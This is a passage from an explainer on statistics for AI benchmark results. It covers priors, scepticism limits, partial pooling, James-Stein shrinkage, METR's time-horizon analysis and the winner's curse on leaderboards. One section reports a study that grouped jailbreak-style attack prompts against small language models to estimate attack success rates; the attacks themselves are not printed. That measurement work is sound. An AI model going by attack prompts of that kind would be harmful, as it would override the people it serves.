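A forecast published before a model is tested can serve as a prior. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025. The median expert predicted that the best model would reach 14% accuracy in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark. When *LiveCodeBench Pro* introduced the benchmark, the best model had solved none of the hard problems.

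After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the set from the third quarter of 2025. According to a reader's comment under the institute's post, this set has 15 hard problems and GPT-5.2 solved five of them.

For a single score, the prior can be a beta distribution. One centred on 14% and worth ten questions adds 1.4 imaginary right answers and 8.6 wrong ones to the results:

posterior mean = (1.4 + 5) / (10 + 15) = 26%

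The 95% credible interval is about 11% to 44%. Without the forecast, the Wilson interval for five out of 15 is 15% to 58%.

Counting the forecast as ten questions is a free choice, because a median shows the middle of the predictions but not their spread. Counting it as five questions would give an estimate of 29%, and counting it as 30 would give 20%. The panel disagreed widely. The median expert predicted 33% by the end of 2030, but a quarter of the superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) predicted at least 60%.

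The panel was also forecasting a different quantity, the year's highest score among all models, while the 26% estimates GPT-5.2's true accuracy on problems of this kind. Shrinkage has no role in answering the panel's question. The institute notes that the best score for 2026 will count as at least 33%, whatever later models score, so the median forecast was too low. It also notes that the problem sets change and that scores on future sets may be lower.

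Forecasters' past errors are a reason to move the prior upward. The institute had earlier found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks. If a tester raises the centre from 14% to 25%, the estimate becomes 30%. The track record of models is a reason to move the prior downward. According to the same comment, the best models at the time of the survey had each solved only one of the 15 problems, and a prior centred on that score would give an estimate of 23%. The estimate varies by seven points across these defensible priors, but the credible interval is 33 points wide, so the small number of problems adds more uncertainty than the choice among these priors.

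### How sceptical a reader must be

Readers who disagree about which prior to use can instead work out which priors would make the claim unconvincing, then judge whether anyone could reasonably hold them.

Held and colleagues trace this idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who applied it to extrasensory perception. The chance of correctly guessing three random digits in a row is 1 in 1,000. If someone does this, anyone who gave extrasensory perception prior odds below 1 in 1,000 can still think it more likely false than true. After 20 correct guesses, a sceptic would have to defend the extreme view that the prior odds were below 1 in 10²⁰.

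Matthews (2018), in *Beyond ‘significance’*, develops this into a method called the Analysis of Credibility. For a significant result, it assumes a sceptic whose prior is a normal distribution centred on zero. It then finds the width at which the 95% credible interval just reaches zero, so that the claim is no longer credible. If the original confidence interval runs from L to U, 95% of this prior lies between plus and minus the scepticism limit:

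scepticism limit = (U − L)² / ( 4√(UL) )

A reader can reject the claim if earlier evidence supports only effects within the limit. A low limit therefore means strong evidence.

Suppose again that the new model solved everything the old one did and six more of the 50 questions. The 95% interval ran from 3 to 21 points, which gives a scepticism limit of 10.2 points. A reader can dismiss this gain, even though it is significant, if comparable updates have never brought more than 10 points. For a 12-point gain on 500 questions at the rates of the running example, the interval is 7.8 to 16.2 points and the limit is only 1.5. To dismiss that gain, a reader would have to believe that updates hardly ever change a score by more than 1.5 points.

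Matthews's method is quick because it needs only a published interval, but it relies on a simplified sceptic. The narrow prior has a mean of 2 points and puts nearly all its weight below the limit of 10.2, so the six-question gain should fail Matthews's test. The full calculation with that prior gives a credible interval from 0.1 to 9.9 points, which just excludes zero. The results differ because Matthews's sceptic expects no gain, while the narrow prior is centred on a small one.

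Held and colleagues apply the method to the RECOVERY trial, which found that corticosteroids reduced deaths among hospital patients with COVID-19. Sceptics could reject this result if outside evidence suggested that such treatments rarely reduce the odds of death by more than 16%. The six other trials in the analysis gave an estimated reduction of about 23%, though with wide uncertainty, so a sceptic would have needed a reason to discount them.

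When a finding has no precedent, there is no earlier evidence to compare with the scepticism limit. Matthews calls such a finding intrinsically credible if its estimate is larger than the limit, which happens when the p-value is at or below 0.013. The six-question gain passes, since its estimate of 12 is above the limit of 10.2. But the normal interval is rough with so few discordant questions, and the gain misses the p-value threshold under both the exact test (0.031) and the mid-p test (0.016).

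The running example has no scepticism limit because its interval already includes zero, so a reader needs no special prior to doubt the gain. For non-significant results, Matthews replaces the sceptic with an advocate, whose prior has 95% of its weight between zero and some upper bound. The method finds the largest upper bound at which the posterior interval still excludes zero. In the running example this bound is nearly 300 points, far more than any possible gain, so every such advocate would be convinced that the gain is real.

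The advocate's prior gives a positive gain a 97.5% chance before the test, so the calculation shows only that someone who already believed in the gain would still believe in it after a split of nine questions to three. The same calculation with a sceptical prior is more useful for judging a developer's claim, because the developer is already an advocate.

### Priors that suit the developer

Matthews describes the common complaint that a prior may reflect misguided opinion, or that an analyst may pick it to get the desired answer. In the running example, a developer who wanted to show a gain could declare a prior mean of 8 points, with a standard deviation of 3, and get an estimate of 8.7 points and a 99.9% chance of a positive gain. The prior alone gives 99.6%, so the test would barely change that probability.

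| Prior for the gain | Chance of a positive gain, before the test | Same chance, after 50 questions | Estimate with 50 questions | Estimate with 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical (mean 0, SD 3) | 50% | 77% | 2.0 points | 8.0 points |
| Narrow (mean 2, SD 3) | 75% | 91% | 3.7 points | 8.7 points |
| Wide (mean 2, SD 10) | 58% | 95% | 8.9 points | 11.6 points |
| Optimistic (mean 8, SD 3) | 99.6% | 99.9% | 8.7 points | 10.7 points |

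A table like this is the best defence. If the developer publishes the raw gain and its standard error along with the results under several priors, readers can see how much depends on the prior and substitute their own. They can quickly recognise the optimistic prior from the chance of a positive gain it assigns before the test. Later researchers also need the raw result, because if they combine estimates that have already been shrunk and then apply a prior, they will shrink them twice.

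The four estimates get closer together with more questions. They range from 2.0 to 8.9 points with 50 questions and from 8.0 to 11.6 with 500. With 500 questions, the gain is almost certainly positive under every one of these priors.

The complaint about subjectivity also applies to reading the raw result's confidence interval as a credible interval. Matthews points out that this reading assumes complete ignorance beforehand, which is rarely justifiable. In the running example, complete ignorance would mean considering a true gain of 60 points as plausible as one of 2.

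van Zwet, Schwab and Senn expect objections to their prior from both sides. Someone who rejects priors may deny that a new trial is comparable with thousands of old ones. A committed Bayesian may find a broad average too crude and want specific knowledge about the treatment. They offer the shrunken result as an addition to other analyses, and suggest using it as a reference point. If there are particular reasons for optimism, the broad average gives a lower bound on the probability of success, and if there are reasons for pessimism, an upper bound.

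A developer could likewise base its prior on the gains from past updates, and would have to state any reasons for expecting a larger gain. This makes it harder to choose a convenient prior, especially if the developer writes it down before the test.

### When progress jumps

Using a prior based on past gains means assuming that future gains will resemble them, which is sometimes false in AI. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. The best model at release scored 0.5%, according to the foundation's paper on the benchmark. In September, the foundation reported a score of 62.7% for OpenAI's new model in the standard test setup (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The same model scored 99.9% in a setup with features that OpenAI had designed, but the 62.7% is the score comparable to the earlier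 0.5%.

If a 50-question test had shown the same 62.2-point jump, the narrow prior would have shrunk it to about 12 points, which is absurd. The prior's normal shape is at fault as well as its width. A normal prior keeps the same fraction of the difference between the observed and expected gain, however large that difference is, so it attributes as large a share of a huge gain to luck as it does of a modest one.

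*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) tested this failure in simulated experiments. The true effects came from a t-distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution and so produces extreme values more often. Shrinkage with a normal prior worked about as well as before when the tails were close to normal, but did worse than the raw estimates when the tails were very heavy.

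The remedy is a prior that also has heavy tails. *On Post-Selection Inference in A/B Tests* (2019) explains that such a prior adjusts larger effects less, so breakthrough features need almost no shrinkage. A simple version for model updates mixes two normal distributions. It assumes that 90% of updates come from the narrow prior and 10% from a distribution with the same mean and a standard deviation of 20 points. The posterior mean is then a weighted average of the two distributions' estimates, and each weight depends on how well that distribution predicted the result.

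| Observed gain | Narrow prior | Heavy-tailed mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 12 points, 50 questions | 3.7 points | 4.3 points |
| 12 points, 500 questions | 8.7 points | 10.0 points |
| 30 points, 50 questions | 6.3 points | 25.4 points |
| 62 points, 50 questions | 12 points | 56 points |

The 30-point gain assumes that the new model wins 16 discordant questions and loses one. This result raises the probability that the update belongs to the exceptional tenth from 10% to 93%, so the estimate stays close to the raw gain. The 12-point gain on 50 questions is unremarkable under either distribution, and the mixture shrinks it nearly as much as the narrow prior does. A tester can therefore use the mixture to allow for breakthroughs while still shrinking ordinary gains.

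A tester can also check whether a prior fits the result. Held and colleagues divide the distance between the estimate and the prior mean by √(s² + τ²), the standard deviation that the prior implies for the observed result. In the running example the ratio is 10/7.3, or 1.4, and a ratio at least that large would occur about 17% of the time. With 500 questions the ratio is 2.7, which would occur less than 1% of the time. The estimate of 8.7 points is then suspect even though the formula is correct, and the tester should reconsider the narrow prior. For the jump of 62.2 points the ratio is 8, which is too large to use that prior at all.

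Using heavy tails requires a judgement about the chance of a breakthrough, which is hard to estimate from a record with few or none. Heavy tails also preserve large errors along with large improvements. If a model gained 30 points because the test questions had leaked into its training data, the mixture would leave most of that gain in place. A very large gain therefore needs a second test on new questions, whatever the prior.

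More data would reduce such doubts, but a developer who is still looking for improvements may have better uses for a limited budget. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) shows that the right strategy depends on whether most of the benefit comes from typical ideas or from rare, large successes. If the tails of the distribution of gains are not too heavy, a few large experiments are best. If they are very heavy, trying many ideas in smaller tests is better, because a small test is enough to spot a huge success. Fifty questions can reveal a 30-point improvement, which the developer can then measure with a larger test.

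## Pooling scores across tasks and models

A developer without a record of earlier updates can often get a prior from the test itself, if the test produces several related scores, such as one model's results in different subjects or several models' results on the same tasks. Partial pooling estimates these scores together and shrinks each one toward their average. The scores should move almost all the way to the average if they differ by no more than chance would explain, and hardly at all if they differ by much more.

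### Learning the amount of shrinkage

Suppose a model answers 20 questions in each of five areas and scores 50%, 55%, 60%, 70% and 90%. The average is 65%. The scores differ partly because the model is truly better in some areas and partly because 20 questions give a noisy result:

variance of the scores = τ² + s²

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true accuracies and s is the standard error of one area's score. The squared distances from the average add up to 1,000, so the variance of the five scores is 1,000/4 = 250. At an accuracy of 65%, s² is 0.65 × 0.35/20 = 0.0114, or 114 in squared percentage points. The expected variance of the scores is τ² + s², so we estimate τ² as 250 − 114 = 136, which makes τ about 11.7 points. Matching the observed variance to its expected value in this way is called the method of moments.

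With these values, the precision-weighted average from the previous section keeps 136/250, or about 54%, of each score's distance from 65%. The score of 90% falls to about 79%, and the score of 50% rises to about 57%. Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes because the analyst estimates the prior from the same data that are then combined with it.

Five scores are too few to estimate τ precisely. If the true accuracies follow a normal distribution, a 95% confidence interval for τ runs from 0 to 44 points. The estimates for all five areas should shrink completely to 65% if τ is 0, but barely move if it is 44 points.

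### Stein's result and the batting averages

In 1961 the statisticians Willard James and Charles Stein published a different rule for the amount of shrinkage. For m scores with the same standard error, the version that shrinks toward the average is

James-Stein estimate = average + (1 − (m − 3)s²/V) × (score − average)

where V is the sum of squared distances from the average. In the example, (m − 3)s²/V is 2 × 114/1,000 = 23%, so each score keeps 77% of its distance.

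| Area's score | Method of moments | James-Stein |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56.8% | 53.4% |
| 55% | 59.5% | 57.3% |
| 60% | 62.3% | 61.1% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 68.9% |
| 90% | 78.6% | 84.3% |

*Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) derives the James-Stein rule from empirical Bayes. The ideal shrinkage fraction is s²/(s² + τ²), and (m − 3)s²/V is an unbiased estimate of it. The method of moments is equivalent to replacing m − 3 with m − 1, which doubles the shrinkage when there are five areas but gives nearly the same result when there are 50.

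The rule works even if its prior is wrong. If there are at least four scores, and they are independent and normally distributed with a known standard error, the rule has a lower expected total squared error than the raw scores, whatever the true values are. Efron and Morris (1977) call this paradoxical because it contradicts the usual belief that nothing beats a simple average. Shrinkage helps because noise makes the raw scores lie further apart, on average, than the true values, and pulling them together corrects for the extra spread.

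With five areas, the expected total squared error falls by 40% if the true accuracies are all equal, and by at least 12% if their spread is about the estimated 11.7 points.

Efron and Morris tested the rule on the 1970 baseball season. They used the first 45 at-bats of 18 players to predict each player's batting average (the share of at-bats that produce a hit) for the rest of the season. The rule moved each player's early average 79% of the way to the group average, on a scale that gives every player about the same standard error. The total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01, and the prediction improved for 15 of the 18 players.

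The gain from shrinkage can be small. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) applied James-Stein shrinkage to a language model's forecasts of real events. Shrinkage reduced the squared error by only 0.9%, while averaging ten runs of the model reduced it by 6.6%.

### When the outlier is real

The guarantee covers the total error, so individual estimates can get worse. Efron and Morris deliberately included Roberto Clemente, an exceptional hitter, who batted .400 in his first 45 at-bats and .346 for the rest of the season. His shrunken estimate was .290, slightly further from .346 than his raw average was. With 18 players, shrinkage can make the expected squared error for one player up to 4.6 times as large.

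The same could happen to the area with a score of 90%. If the model's true accuracy there is 90%, the method of moments gives an estimate 11 points too low. A developer who cares about the average error over all areas should accept that risk, but there is less reason to accept it if the developer mainly wants to know whether the model is exceptional in that area.

Efron and Morris reduce the problem by limiting how far shrinkage can move any estimate. One version of the limit cuts the worst-case error from 4.6 to 1.5 times the raw error and keeps 80% of shrinkage's reduction in error. It put Clemente at .351, close to his true average. But because the limit applies to every extreme score, whether it comes from talent or luck, it also restricted the correction for Thurman Munson, who started at .178 and then hit .316.

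Another remedy is a heavy-tailed group distribution, like the prior that allows for breakthroughs. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) uses a t-distribution this way to compare two machine-learning methods on many datasets. Its model shrinks the difference on each dataset toward the average difference, and the data help determine how heavy the tails are.

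Outside knowledge is better than either remedy. Clemente's earlier seasons had already shown that he was better than the average player. If one of the five areas is simple arithmetic and the others are advanced mathematics, we should expect a high score in arithmetic, so shrinking it toward the average of the others makes little sense. The statistical model can instead predict each area's accuracy from its difficulty and shrink the score toward that prediction.

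### A hierarchical logistic model

The methods so far treat scores as normally distributed and equally noisy. A three-level hierarchical logistic model instead uses the counts of right and wrong answers, so the areas can have different numbers of questions.

First, the number of correct answers in area j follows a binomial distribution, with nⱼ questions and a true accuracy pⱼ:

correct answersⱼ ~ Binomial(nⱼ, pⱼ)

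Second, the model converts each accuracy to log-odds, which can take any value. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 65% becomes 0.62 and 90% becomes 2.20:

αⱼ = log( pⱼ / (1 − pⱼ) )

Third, the log-odds of all areas come from a common distribution with an unknown mean and spread:

αⱼ ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

The mean μ and the spread τ also need priors. A program then draws thousands of combinations of μ, τ and all the αⱼ from the posterior and converts them back to accuracies. Because τ varies from draw to draw, the intervals include the uncertainty about how much to shrink, which the method-of-moments calculation ignores.

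The UK AI Security Institute's HiBayES framework uses models of this kind. Luettgau and colleagues add levels to them, with benchmarks nested within subject areas and subject areas within AI models. They recommend the approach especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 results.

With so few results, the prior for τ matters a lot. In their first example, Luettgau and colleagues give the spread between areas a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, which puts 95% of its weight below about 0.2, or 4 to 5 percentage points at an accuracy of 65%. With τ at 0.1, the area that scored 90% on 20 questions would have an estimate of about 66%. Their example had thousands of questions, enough data to outweigh the prior. A tester who used the same prior for a small evaluation would remove almost all differences between areas before looking at the data.

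The generalized linear mixed models in NIST's report AI 800-3 also have a logistic form. They estimate a capability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question, and the difficulties come from a common distribution.

### Comparisons with simple averages

In their first example, Luettgau and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimated Claude's accuracy at 47% in coding and 84% in reasoning, close to the raw scores. Its overall estimate was midway between the two, whereas the raw average over all questions is about 78% because most of the questions tested reasoning.

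Luettgau and colleagues consider the raw average an overestimate. It differs from their estimate because theirs gives the two areas equal weight, which has little to do with shrinkage. Averaging the two area scores by hand gives the same midpoint. They concede this, but object that the standard error of such an average would be unreliable, which is a fair point with only two areas.

They also conclude that conventional error bars are too narrow. However, they compare one standard error with a 95% interval, which is about four times as wide from end to end. An ordinary 95% interval for the coding score runs from 44% to 50%, and theirs runs from 44% to 49%. In a second example, with two AI models and four benchmarks, the hierarchical model showed the same two clear differences as ordinary t-tests. Neither example shows much benefit from pooling, because the samples were already large.

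The approach was more useful in a third example, on the agent benchmark GAIA. Agents tended either to pass all ten attempts at a task or to fail all ten. A statistical model that let each task's chance of success vary around the predicted value fitted these results better than one that did not. The two models differ in form, which can matter as much as the amount of pooling.

NIST compared mixed models with simple averages for 22 language models on three benchmarks. Both methods gave similar estimates of accuracy on new questions, but the mixed models usually gave narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions, such as the shape of the distribution of question difficulties. NIST claims the advantage only for well-specified mixed models, and notes that the method offers some ways to check the assumptions.

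The mixed models also showed that on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, chemistry was harder for the tested AI models than physics or biology. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the AI models, so the average score for each label would be a poor target for shrinkage.

### Whether pooling replaces corrections for many tests

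Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that partial pooling usually makes corrections such as Bonferroni's unnecessary. A correction leaves the estimates where they are and demands stronger evidence. Pooling moves the estimates toward each other, which also makes false positives rarer. If all groups have the same standard error s,

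pooled z-score = ordinary z-score × 1/√(1 + s²/τ²)

A z-score is a difference divided by its standard error or, after pooling, by its posterior standard deviation. Pooling shrinks the estimated difference proportionally more than its uncertainty, so the z-score falls. It falls most when the true differences between groups are small.

In the five-area example, the gap between the best and worst areas is 40 points, with an ordinary z-score of 2.65 and a p-value of 0.008. Bonferroni correction and pooling both make this evidence weaker than it first appears. Because there are ten pairs of areas, Bonferroni requires a p-value below 0.005. Pooling multiplies the z-score by 0.74, reducing it to 1.96, right at the usual significance threshold.

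Gelman and colleagues tested the idea with simulations based on a study of exam coaching at eight schools. In each of 1,000 simulations, they drew true effects with a standard deviation of 5 points, added noise with standard errors between 9 and 18 points, and compared all 28 pairs of schools.

| | Separate estimates | Pooled estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one significant difference | 47% | 5% |
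| Share of all comparisons that were significant | 7% | 0.5% |
| Share of significant differences with the correct sign | 63% | 89% |

When the true effects were spread twice as widely, 12% of the separate comparisons and 3% of the pooled ones were significant, and the share with the correct sign rose to 86% for the separate comparisons and 96% for the pooled ones. Pooling can also find more differences than a standard correction, as it did for the average mathematics scores of US states, which clearly differ.

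Partial pooling has a similar advantage for the laboratory with 100 changes to a model, 20 of them helpful. When the laboratory tested each change separately, it found 6 true gains and 4 false ones. If each helpful change adds 10 points and the standard error is 6.7, a Bonferroni correction would find an average of 0.5 true gains and almost no false ones. Partial pooling, using a normal group distribution with the right mean and spread, would find about 1.4 true gains and 0.1 false ones.

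The result is different if 99 changes do nothing and one adds 30 points. The group distribution is then so narrow that pooling shrinks an observed gain of 30 points to about 5, with a 95% interval that just includes zero. The same gain is 4.5 standard errors from zero, so it would easily pass a Bonferroni-corrected test. Pooling with a normal distribution fails here because the true effects, one large and 99 zero, are far from normally distributed.

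Gelman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach relies more on the model being right. They also accept ordinary corrections for multiple comparisons where true effects are nearly zero, as in a study that claimed attractive parents have more daughters. Their simulations favour pooling because they drew the true effects from a normal distribution, as the method assumes.

Some later work applies the argument by Gelman and colleagues too broadly. The protection comes from giving the compared effects a common distribution and estimating its spread from the data. Luettgau and colleagues say that HiBayES needs no correction because it estimates all parameters at once, but an ordinary regression does that too, without shrinking any of them. In the GAIA example, the equations give the effect of reasoning effort a separate mean for each AI model and difficulty level, with a fixed, wide prior.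 The estimate of each effect therefore depends little on the others, so the argument doesn't cover comparisons between them.

*Generics in science communication* (2026), a study of how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret scientific claims, does not correct for multiple comparisons because its model pools across participants and scientific conclusions. Such pooling shrinks the estimates for individual participants and conclusions, but it does not shrink a difference between groups of participants unless the model also pools the group effects. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) is more careful about when corrections can be omitted. It calls the issue of repeated Bayesian comparisons unclear and requires all the compared parameters to come from a common distribution.

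Pooling also can't account for results that never enter the statistical model. A developer who runs 20 benchmarks and pools only the best five will shrink those five scores toward an average that is too high.

### Pooling similar prompts

Testers who want to pool related questions must first decide which questions belong together. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups prompts with similar numbers. The method treats the number of groups as unknown, with a prior centred on about half the number of prompts. It assumes that all prompts in a group have the same chance of success, and the final score is the average over groups.

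They tested the method on two small language models with four sets of attack prompts, running each prompt 25 times. Grouping reduced the error in predicting results on held-out prompts by 4% to 73%. They estimate that counting every prompt as independent overstates the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

The improvement in prediction is good evidence that similar prompts produce similar results. The scores and intervals need more caution because each group counts equally, so 20 versions of one attack together have the same weight as a single unusual attack. A tester may want this weighting, but it estimates a different quantity from the plain average.

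The grouped intervals are also mostly narrower than the ordinary ones, even though the method counts fewer independent prompts. On one set of attacks, the ordinary interval was 22% to 40% and the grouped one was 24% to 28%. The grouped intervals are narrower because they apply only to the fixed set of attack types in the test. A tester predicting success rates for new types needs a wider interval.

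A prior that looks harmless can distort a result. One of the comparison methods treated every prompt as its own group and gave each a uniform prior. On a test where attacks succeeded in 4% of attempts, it estimated a success rate of 7%, with an interval that excluded 4%. The prior in effect added one success and one failure to the 25 attempts at each prompt, so adding more prompts didn't reduce the shift toward 50%.

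### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, provides a prominent example of shrinkage towards the wrong target. Its best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task at which an AI model succeeds half the time, where length is how long a skilled person needs. Models usually finish much faster than people, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works alone for four hours.

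The January 2026 version of the test, *Time Horizon 1.1*, has 228 tasks, mostly in software and research. They take people from about a second to more than 20 hours. METR typically has each model attempt each task eight times, then fits a logistic curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the model's 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. Solving the formula for a success rate of 80% gives the 80% horizon:

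80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

A model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour if β is 1 and 15 minutes if β is 0.5. One of the method's main developers at METR warns that the two horizons are therefore not independent estimates. Better results on very hard tasks can flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon.

METR calculates confidence intervals with a bootstrap that resamples families of similar tasks, then tasks within families, then attempts at each task. The intervals are wide. In January, METR gave these horizons:

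| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

The previous version of the test had 170 tasks and put the upper limit for Opus 4.5 at 1,268 minutes. Increasing the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 helped to narrow the interval. The new tasks also raised the estimated horizon of GPT-5 by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. The errors are somewhat smaller in comparisons between models, because the models attempt the same tasks and their results are correlated.

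### A penalty with the wrong target

Until 3 March 2026, METR's program subtracted a penalty proportional to β² when it fitted a curve to each model's results. This penalty acted like a normal prior centred on zero, so it shrank every slope toward zero.

A flatter curve raises a strong model's 50% horizon. Suppose a model's results show that it succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks, but the test has few tasks long enough to measure where the model starts to fail. The curve crosses 50% at eight hours if β is 1, and at 11.3 hours if the penalty reduces β to 0.8. For weak models, the penalty tended to lower the 50% horizon.

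In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), METR calls the penalty a mistake. Removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The January figures in the table predate this correction.

A prior centred on a slope of zero pulls the estimates toward a value that is clearly wrong for any model. With that slope, a model would succeed on half of all tasks, whether they took a person one second or one day.

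METR then tried shrinking each model's slope toward a more sensible target, the average slope of all the models. It left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted the curve to the rest and predicted the results on the missing family. Stronger shrinkage always improved these predictions, and the best version gave every model the same slope. According to METR, the noise from estimating a separate slope for each model outweighs the benefit.

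With a slope shared across models, the estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then the longest of any model, is about 8 hours 20 minutes, judging from METR's noise-adjusted figures. With its own slope, the estimate is 11 hours 59 minutes. The predictions on held-out task families favour the lower figure only moderately. Several other curves predicted nearly as well. The held-out tasks also came from a test with no tasks longer than 30 hours, and good predictions within that range don't guarantee the right slope near its upper end.

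### Other choices behind the horizon

The choice of a logistic curve also mattered, not just its slope. Strong models sometimes fail very short tasks, though the curve gives such failures almost no probability. Fitting them flattens the curve and raises the horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from about 12 hours to 9, even though its performance was strictly better.

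| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Other reasonable success curves | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Private tasks only | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually within 5% to 10% for others |
| Task lengths capped at 8 hours | 10% to 15% lower for recent models |
| Correction for noisy task lengths | Roughly 25% to 40% lower for Opus 4.6, very uncertain |
| No weighting by family size, or no very short tasks | Less than 10% either way |

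Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR counted only private tasks. METR had published about 15% of the tasks, so a model could have seen them in training. Almost all of the drop came from excluding RE-Bench, a set of five public tasks in AI research engineering. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of attempts on four of them, while Opus 4.5 had succeeded in at most half. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised RE-Bench. METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

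The task lengths are also estimates. In January, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It calculates that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are more likely to be too high, for the same reason that the highest scores are more likely to be lucky, and this inflates the horizons of the strongest models. To correct for this, METR adds more noise to the lengths, measures how the horizons change, and extrapolates back to zero noise. METR stresses that this kind of extrapolation is fragile.

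These reductions overlap, so they can't be added together. The correction for noisy lengths lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36% with separate slopes, but by only 6% with a common slope. After the correction, the four methods that METR could compare on all tasks gave horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. On private tasks alone, they gave between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes.

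METR finds that the results of reasonable alternative analyses generally stay within its published intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction. It considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the analysis. But the alternatives mostly lower the strongest models' 50% horizons, so their effect is partly systematic. A common slope is the best supported of these changes, because it improved predictions on tasks not used to fit the curve. The penalty toward zero had no such support, although both are forms of shrinkage that make the estimated slopes less noisy.

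## Why the highest score is usually too high

Partial pooling lowers the highest score in a group because that score probably reflects more good luck than the others. Statisticians call this upward bias the winner's curse. It affects the top score on every leaderboard and the results of any developer who tests several versions of a model and publishes the best score.

### Equally good models on one test

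Suppose two models both have a true accuracy of 60% and take the same 50-question test. Each score has a standard error of 6.9 points. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, the difference between the scores also has a standard error of 6.9 points. The scores differ only by luck, and the average gap between them is 0.8 of that standard error, or 5.5 points. The higher score is half of that gap above the average of the two, so it is about 2.8 points too high on average, even though each model's score is unbiased before anyone picks the higher one.

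For any number of equally good models,

expected excess of the top score = c × √(1 − ρ) × standard error of one score

Here ρ is the correlation between the models' results, and c is the average highest value among as many independent draws from a standard normal distribution as there are models. The value of c is 0.56 for two models, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100. Correlation reduces the bias because luck that the models share doesn't affect which one scores highest.

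| Equally good models | 50 questions | 200 questions | 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 points | 1.4 points | 0.9 points |
| 10 | 7.5 points | 3.8 points | 2.4 points |
| 100 | 12.3 points | 6.1 points | 3.9 points |

The bias, like the standard error, halves when the test has four times as many questions. It grows slowly with the number of models, rising by about 60% when the number goes from ten to 100.

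The bias is also larger when the models are closer in true accuracy. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) simulated two models with true accuracies of 50% and 50.5% on 500 tasks. The worse model won 43% of the time, and the winning score averaged 1.2 points above the winner's true accuracy. When the true accuracies were 50% and 60%, the better model nearly always won and the bias was less than 0.01 points.

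### Resampling a leaderboard

Nobody knows the true accuracies on a real leaderboard, so Xu and colleagues estimate the bias by treating the observed results as if they were the whole population of tasks. The results form a table with a row for each task and a column for each model. A program draws m rows at random, with replacement, where m is smaller than the number of tasks N. It ranks the models on these rows and takes the one in first place. It then subtracts that model's score on the full test from its score in the resample. In this exercise the full-test score counts as the truth, so the difference is pure luck. After 5,000 resamples,

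correction = √(m/N) × average excess of the resample's winner

The square root adjusts for the extra noise in the smaller resamples. The program does the same for second place, third place and so on. It draws whole rows, as the Romano-Wolf method does, which preserves the correlation between the models' results.

An ordinary bootstrap, which draws as many rows as there are tasks, underestimates the bias when the leading models are nearly equal. The gaps between their observed scores are then mostly luck, but the bootstrap treats them as real, so the observed leader wins too many resamples. Smaller resamples are noisier, so these accidental gaps matter less, but if the resamples are too small, the noise hides real gaps as well. Xu and colleagues set the resample size m to N^0.9, which is 268 for a test of 500 tasks.

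The method assumes that the tasks are independent draws from one population, that marks lie between 0 and 1, and that the set of models is fixed. It allows any correlation between models. Xu and colleagues prove that the correction removes the main part of the bias as the number of tasks grows, but their proof also assumes that the models fall into tiers of exactly equal ability with clear gaps between them. They call this assumption an idealization and warn that the correction can remove too little bias or too much when real gaps are about as large as the noise. Even in the simulation with a 10-point gap, the correction subtracted 0.18 points from a score that had almost no bias.

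### Fourteen leaderboards

Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmarks. The corrections to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and seven were larger than one point.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Correction | Models in the leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench v2 (real user requests) | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 0.09 points | 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 0.90 points | 13 |
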